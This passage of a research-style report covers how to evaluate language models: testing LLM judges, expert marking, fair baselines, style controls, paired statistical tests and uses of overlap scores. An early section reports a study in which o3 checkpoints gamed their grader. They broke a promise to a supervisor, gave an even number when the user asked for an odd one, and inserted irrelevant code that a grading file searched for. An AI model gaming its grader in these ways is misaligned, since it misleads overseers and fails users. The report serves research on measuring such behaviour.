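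Before relying on a judge, researchers can test it on outputs whose correctness they know. *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* (Frick, Li and colleagues) provides 32 answers to each of 2,555 prompts, with labels based on verifiable correctness, and 16,038 pairs of chatbot answers with users' preferences. Keeping the two sets separate is useful because a judge could predict what users like and still be poor at recognizing correct answers.

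### Graders that the model has trained on

Metric interference is also a risk with judges and checkers, because a model trained on one may learn what scores well instead of what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training.

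The researchers made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents. One copy learned that its grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then got a coding task they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
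|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The two copies differ only in what they learned about the grader and OpenAI's leadership, so the gap between them measures how far the grader's supposed wishes outweigh the leadership's. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader also rose on average during training, though unevenly.

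In one example, which Højmark and colleagues selected as an illustration, a user asked for an odd number, but attached data showed that the grader rewarded even numbers, and the model gave an even one. In another, a model found a grading file that searched for a particular piece of code, so it added that code. The code had nothing to do with the task, but a pattern-matching grader would have scored the addition as an improvement.

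Measuring progress with a grader that had no part in training is safer. Lilienthal and colleagues trained with GPT-oss as the grader and reported only Haiku's scores. One model's accuracy, as graded by Haiku, still rose from 4.7% to 18.3%, so the model had not only learned to score well with GPT-oss. But two graders may share weaknesses, as Gemini and GPT-5 did on the summaries.

### Expert marking

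Experts can question the task as well as the answer, so they are the best choice when a reference may be wrong or a rubric may omit something important. But their judgements vary. Raters agreed on only 73% of the SEAHORSE summaries, and in the physics study by Anand and colleagues, a human ranker put two wrong answers above two right ones. Experts therefore need clear criteria, and at least two should mark some of the same answers so that researchers can measure agreement.

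The main drawback is the amount of expert time required. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems to create SWE-bench Verified. The later audit used at least six engineers for each of 138 problems and still found serious flaws in most of them. Specialized subjects also have few qualified markers. Chandra and colleagues estimate that a world expert would need about a day or less to solve a typical *TheoPhysEval* problem, and they doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of its 50 problems.

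One way to reduce the cost is to have experts check a random sample of an automatic grader's verdicts. If they find no errors in *n* verdicts, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the error rate (by Wilson's method) is

$$\frac{1.96^2}{n+1.96^2}$$

If experts check 50 verdicts and find no errors, the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval for the error rate is 7.1%. With 202 verdicts, it is 1.9%. Xie and colleagues had people check 203 programs that their method had called faulty, including a random sample of 202, and none of the findings was overturned. Because the sample included only programs called faulty, it can't show how many bugs the method missed. To estimate both error rates, experts have to check both accepted and rejected answers.

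Expert marking is most useful when other checks disagree, a strong model contradicts the reference, or a judge is about to grade a new kind of task. It may have to be the main measure for open-ended work. OpenAI calls grading by trained reviewers resource-intensive but increasingly necessary.

### Matching the check to the task

| Task | Main check | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| Writing short programs | Hidden tests, reported as pass@1 and pass@k | Mutation score, and a trial of the tests on known correct programs |
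| Fixing bugs in large software projects | Tests for the bug and for existing features | Engineers' review of the tests and a sample of fixes |
| Problems with a number or formula as the answer | Answer checker with rules for units and rounding | Several sets of input values, and expert review of disputed references |
| Proving theorems | Proof checker such as Lean | Comparison of the formal statement with the question |
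| Multi-step derivations | Answer checker and step checker, reported separately | Expert reading of a sample, including solutions with right answers |
| Factual explanations | LLM judge with a rubric, not used in training | Expert marks for a sample of accepted and rejected answers |
| Summaries, translations and other writing | Human comparisons without model names | Specialized metrics for particular qualities, and a check on length |

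## How can a comparison show that a gain is more than a change of wording?

To show that a gain is more than a change of wording, a study can make correctness its main outcome and compare the trained model with the best that the starting model can do without preference training. The study can also report overlap scores, but they can't replace the correctness check.

Some parts of such a study are established practice. Others follow from how overlap scores work, and few researchers have tried them.

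| Part of the study | Basis |
|---|---|
| Same grader, sampling settings and number of attempts for every model | Established |
| Prompted and supervised baselines | Established, but often poorly run |
| Repeated runs, and a paired test on the same questions | Established in statistics, often missing in practice |
| Regression on length and formatting | Established for votes and LLM judges |
| Rewriting all outputs in one style | Tried in research on judges |
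| References in a second style, a wrong-answer control, changed numbers | Mainly reasoning |
| Keeping templates apart | Mainly reasoning |

Much of the evidence below comes from models rewarded for correct mathematics answers, but the same comparisons work for models trained on preference pairs.

### Baselines that give the starting model a fair chance

An untuned model may score badly only because its prompt or answer format doesn't suit the test. In a 2025 essay, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven reinforcement-learning papers and found that most of them reported starting accuracies well below official or standardized figures. For example, Shao and colleagues' experiments with random rewards started from 49.4% on MATH-500, but Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues measured 64.3% for the same model (*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, 2025).

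A higher starting figure doesn't cancel the gain by itself, since the better setup might raise the trained model's accuracy too. Both models have to go through the same evaluation. Hochlehnert and colleagues did this for several versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 64.3% | 20.7% | 8.7% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 76.9% | 22.7% | 10.7% |
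| LIMR | 76.5% | 30.7% | 7.8% |
| Oat-Zero | 79.4% | 28.0% | 8.8% |
| Developer's own tuned version | 82.9% | 15.7% | 10.7% |

Reinforcement learning still added 12 to 15 points on MATH-500. The results were worse for models that had already learned from a stronger model's solutions. One of these, OpenRS, was originally reported to gain 10% to 15% on several tests, but the new evaluation found no statistically significant improvement. Another, DeepScaleR, clearly improved.

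A simple baseline is to prompt the starting model with a few worked examples in the reference format and measure how much its scores rise. Even less prompting may be enough, since *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites a finding that a short opening cue, such as "Alright" for the model Qwen3, recovers much of the gain from reinforcement learning.

Prompt format doesn't explain all of the improvement, however. In *Reachability Is Not Realization*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) used each model's usual prompt format, and then one shared prompt, to compare models before and after training. Between 41% and 50% of the improvement remained with the shared prompt.

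The measured gain can also depend on the program that extracts answers from the outputs. Lyu scored one set of stored outputs with different public programs and got gains of 30.6, 1.0 and −1.8 points. Lyu recommends naming the program, reporting how often it finds an answer in the starting model's outputs, and rescoring the same outputs with a second program.

Supervised tuning on the same data is a harder baseline to beat, because it shows what a model can learn from the reference solutions alone. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) found that several recent methods that mix supervised and reward training had beaten a faulty version of this baseline. A bug in the training library DeepSpeed discarded all but the first small batch in each update, and another bug weighted the batches wrongly. Fixing both raised the supervised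 model's average over six benchmarks from 48.3 to 54.0.

On six mathematics tests, the corrected supervised model averaged 52.2, and further training with GRPO, an ordinary reward-training method, raised its average to 57.0. The best of the new mixed methods had a reported average of 53.2. Correcting the baseline therefore removed most of the mixed methods' apparent advantage, but GRPO still added 4.8 points.

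Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, gave every model the same extra training before testing it. Each model trained on one example with a known answer, then on the benchmark's questions without their answers, with a reward for matching its own most common answer to each question. Before this training, tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored an average of 27 points higher than the model they started from. Afterward, the gap almost disappeared, although a model trained on a stronger model's solutions kept its lead.

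Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains come from familiarity with the task. But the practice they gave the starting model was itself reinforcement learning, so it may have improved the model's mathematics as well as its format. Their result therefore supports only the weaker claim that the starting model could catch up with little training.

Every model also needs the same number of attempts. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) warns that papers often report pass@k for the trained model while giving the starting model far fewer attempts.

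Some gains would probably remain when compared against all these baselines. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) reports that a model solved 96% of hard graph-colouring problems on the first attempt after long reinforcement learning, compared with 12% for its starting model.

### Controls for style

One way to control for style is to have a language model rewrite both models' outputs in the same style, then score them again. If the trained model's lead in overlap disappears but its lead in correctness remains, the overlap lead came from style. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) describes a usable method in which GPT-4.1 receives an answer and a sample of the target style, then keeps the answer's meaning but otherwise takes its wording from the sample.

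Rewriting can also change things it should leave alone. *RATE* (2024) describes a test in which a language model changes one attribute of a text and then changes it back. The reward model's scores did not return to their original distribution, so the rewriting had altered something else. A rewriter given a worked solution might even correct a mistake in it. Researchers should therefore withhold the reference solution from the rewriter and compare each final answer before and after rewriting.

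This kind of test can also show that style is not the cause. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), LLM judges had trouble grading students' mathematics. To test whether this was because students write less neatly than language models, the researchers rewrote 72 solutions that a judge had misgraded in a standard format. The judge still misgraded 88.9% of them.

LLM judges do respond strongly to style in other cases. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared pairs of answers with the same content, one in Markdown and one in plain prose. On a sample of 30 pairs, four of the five judges chose Markdown 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average.

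Another control is to add references in a second style. In the earlier worked example, mean overlap was 0.30 + 0.60s + 0.05a, where s is the share of outputs in the reference's style and a is accuracy. If someone rewrites the references in the model's style and the scores for the two styles swap, mean overlap with the new references is 0.30 + 0.60(1 − s) + 0.05a.

| | Original references | Second-style references | Average |
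|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.375 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Only style changes | 0.675 | 0.555 | 0.615 |
| Only accuracy changes | 0.390 | 0.870 | 0.630 |

Averaging the scores against the two sets of references cancels out the change in style and leaves the small effect of accuracy. Real styles won't be perfectly symmetrical, so the cancellation won't be exact, but a score that rises against one set and falls against the other clearly indicates that the wording changed.

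Researchers can also train a control model on solutions written in the style of the references but with wrong answers, using the same method and amount of data. If the control's overlap with the references rises as much as that of the model trained on correct solutions, the rise isn't evidence of better problem-solving. They should also measure the control's correctness, because Shao and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by rewarding particular wrong answers.

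The closest existing control uses random rewards. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) took versions of OLMo-2-7B saved at different points in pretraining and trained them on synthetic school mathematics. For one late version, which started at 2.5% accuracy, correct rewards raised accuracy by 79.5 points on average and random rewards by 4.3. In this case, nearly all the gain depended on rewarding correct answers.

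The simplest test, which needs no training, is to take correct solutions, change the one number that decides whether each is right, and measure how far the overlap score falls. In the car example, changing 24 to 48 lowered METEOR by about 6 points out of 100. If that were typical, 17 more right answers per 100 questions would raise the average by only about 1 point, as long as the rest of the wording stayed the same. By comparison, Mistral's METEOR score rose by 33 points in the physics study.

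### Adjusting for style with regression

When people or LLM judges choose between outputs, researchers can estimate how much of a model's lead goes with length or formatting. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, did this for a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares each model's answers with a baseline's. They modelled the chance that model m beats baseline b on question x as

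$$\sigma\Big(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi\,\tanh\!\big(\tfrac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{s}\big)+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\Big)$$

The θ terms represent the models, ℓ is answer length, s is the standard deviation of the length differences, and the last term accounts for question difficulty. The tanh function levels off, so each extra word matters less once the length difference is large. After fitting the formula, they set the length term to zero and recalculated the win rate to estimate the result for answers of equal length.

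In a test of the length adjustment, one GPT-4 model was asked to be concise or detailed. Its ordinary win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while its length-controlled win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%.

In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added headings, bold text and lists as variables in a similar regression on users' votes. They warn that a step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and better, so some of what the regression attributes to length may be quality.

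Adjusting for how answers are written can remove a real effect. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time when it writes out its steps and 40% when it doesn't. Training raises the share of answers with steps from 20% to 80%, so accuracy rises from 46% to 64%. A regression that holds the presence of steps constant shows no gain, because accuracy is unchanged within each group, yet the trained model solves 18 more problems per 100. The regression measures only whether the model improved in some way other than by writing out its steps.

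For this reason, the main correctness result should not be adjusted for style. A style-adjusted result can help explain where a gain came from, or test whether a judge's preference depends on length.

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, applied such adjustments to about 137,000 votes in a French chatbot arena. Adjusting for formatting, length and language moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten ranks. But the raw ranking's correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of model ability, was 0.72, compared with 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after the full adjustment. The drop from 0.72 to 0.70 could easily be chance. The researchers found no evidence that adjusted rankings measure ability better and recommended publishing both versions.

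The individual coefficients also need caution, because longer answers tend to have more bold text and lists, and the data can't fully separate the effects of length, bold text and lists. More bold text went with 27% higher odds of winning on its own, but 11% higher odds once the researchers included all the other features.

Regression works poorly if one model's answers are always longer than the other's, because there are no comparisons at equal length. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) raises this concern about a model whose answers had grown by 1,883 characters on average. It suggests prompting models for shorter and longer answers to supply the missing comparisons.

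### Keeping templates apart

If a model trains on nine versions of a question that differ only in their numbers, a tenth version in the test set is not new to it. All versions of a question should therefore go together in either the training data or the test data. If the dataset doesn't record which questions share a template, researchers can replace every number with a placeholder, group similar questions by their embeddings, and check the groups by hand.

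Researchers can measure the effect of templates with two test sets. One contains training templates with new numbers, and the other contains only new templates. A gain that appears only on the first set probably comes from learning the training templates.

The AIME results above raise a similar concern. LIMR gained 10 points on the 2024 competition but lost about 1 on the 2025 one. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret such patterns as overfitting to existing tests. But the 2025 questions are harder, and each year has only 30, so this evidence is only suggestive.

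### A paired test

Both models answer the same questions, so the comparison depends on the questions where their results differ. Suppose that on 500 questions, the trained model gets 60 right that the starting model got wrong, and 40 wrong that the starting model got right. The net gain is 20 questions out of 500, or 4 percentage points.

If training made no difference, each of the 100 changed results would be equally likely to go either way, and the difference between the two counts would have a standard deviation of √100. McNemar's test divides the observed difference by this:

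$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}=\frac{60-40}{\sqrt{100}}=2.0$$

This corresponds to a p-value of 0.046, just below the usual 5% threshold, but an exact calculation gives 0.057, just above it. The 95% interval for the gain runs from about 0.1 to 7.9 points, so the result is promising but far from certain. Treating the two sets of answers as independent would ignore the pairing and, if accuracy was around 50%, give a statistic of only about 1.3.

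Li and colleagues report such counts for four comparisons of 300 questions each. In each comparison, the trained model gained between 11 and 68 right answers and lost between 6 and 24. The largest improvement, 14.7 points, came from 68 gained and 24 lost, for a statistic of 4.6. The smallest, 1.7 points, came from 11 gained and 6 lost, for a statistic of only 1.2.

Total scores can sometimes limit the possible results even without question-level data. In the physics study by Anand and colleagues, Mistral went from 21 to 38 right answers out of 100. If the questions were the same, at most 38 answers were newly right and 21 newly wrong, so the statistic was at least 17/√59, or 2.2. LLaMA-2 rose from 9 to 18, which gives a minimum of 1.7, too low to establish significance.

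To have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of δ at the 5% significance level, a study needs about 7.85d/δ² questions, where d is the share of questions whose result changes. If d = 0.20, the study needs about 980 questions to detect a 4-point gain and 3,900 to detect a 2-point gain.

Templates reduce the amount of independent evidence. Suppose the 500 questions are ten versions each of 50 templates, and the changes have a correlation of 0.5 within a template. The variance is then 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 times as large, and the statistic falls from 2.0 to about 0.85. The analysis should treat the template as the unit, for example by resampling whole templates.

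### Repeated samples and training runs

Hochlehnert and colleagues found that accuracy on AIME 2024 varied by up to 15 points between random seeds, the numbers that determine a model's random choices. They recommend at least ten evaluation runs on small benchmarks.

Sampling several answers per question reduces this noise, but not the uncertainty that comes from having a limited number of questions. In the paired example, the standard error of the gain is about 2.0 points. If three quarters of the variance comes from random sampling, ten answers per question would reduce the standard error to about 1.1, and unlimited answers would reduce it only to 1.0. With several answers per question, researchers can analyze the average change per question instead of using McNemar's test.

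Even a precise comparison of two finished models covers only one training run. To learn whether the method works, researchers have to repeat the training with different seeds. If three runs gained 2, 4 and 6 points, the average gain would be 4, but its 95% confidence interval would extend from about −1 to 9.

In *Why2Speak* (2026), two versions of GRPO scored 0.520 and 0.549, compared with 0.536 before reinforcement learning. These differences were within the variation between training runs, so the study treats the three models as equivalent.

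### Correcting a cheap score with human marks

A small set of human marks can correct an automatic grader that scores every output. Let f be the grader's mark, N the total number of outputs, and y the human mark on a random sample of n outputs. The corrected accuracy is

$$\hat a=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}f_i+\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j-f_j)$$

Suppose a judge accepts 52% of the starting model's answers and 62% of the trained model's. In the human-marked samples, its acceptance rate is 2 points too high for the starting model and 7 points too high for the trained one. The corrected accuracies are 50% and 55%, so the gain is 5 points instead of 10. Each model needs its own correction, because training may have taught the model to make errors that the judge misses.

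The human work this saves depends on the correlation ρ between the automatic score and the human marks. With the best weighting and many unmarked outputs, the number of human marks needed falls by a fraction ρ². At a correlation of 0.16, which Naik found between CodeBERTScore and passing tests, the saving is under 3%.

An LLM judge can save more human marking. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) checked their judge on 1,920 human-marked responses. It agreed with people 98.4% of the time on safety, 77.6% on factual accuracy and 63.2% on conciseness. If the verdicts are split evenly between yes and no, 77.6% agreement means a correlation of about 0.55, which would save roughly 30% of the human marks.

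### What overlap scores can still be used for

Overlap scores are useful when the question is how similar two texts are, such as when checking whether a model copies its training data. Long runs of words shared with training solutions are unlikely to be chance, unless they are stock phrases. A memorization test can compare the model's outputs with both the training solutions and other solutions to the same problems that were not in its training data. If the outputs share many long runs with the training solutions and few with the others, the model has probably memorized some of the text. Word matching misses reworded copies, so embeddings are a useful second check.

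Researchers can also use overlap scores to track changes in style during training. For this, comparing the trained model's outputs with the starting model's works better than comparing them with the references. Comparing several outputs for the same prompt shows whether they are becoming more alike. Janiak and colleagues generated 16 responses per prompt and measured their variety with embedding similarity, an n-gram score and a model that tests whether one response implies another. A sudden change in such measures can help researchers choose which outputs to read, but it doesn't show whether the answers got better or worse.

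Finally, overlap can estimate how much editing an output needs to become the reference. CodeBERTScore was much better at this than at predicting whether code works. The estimate is useful if a programmer or translator has to produce something close to the reference. If they only need a correct result, it is better to record the changes they make, since an output that differs greatly from the reference may need no editing.
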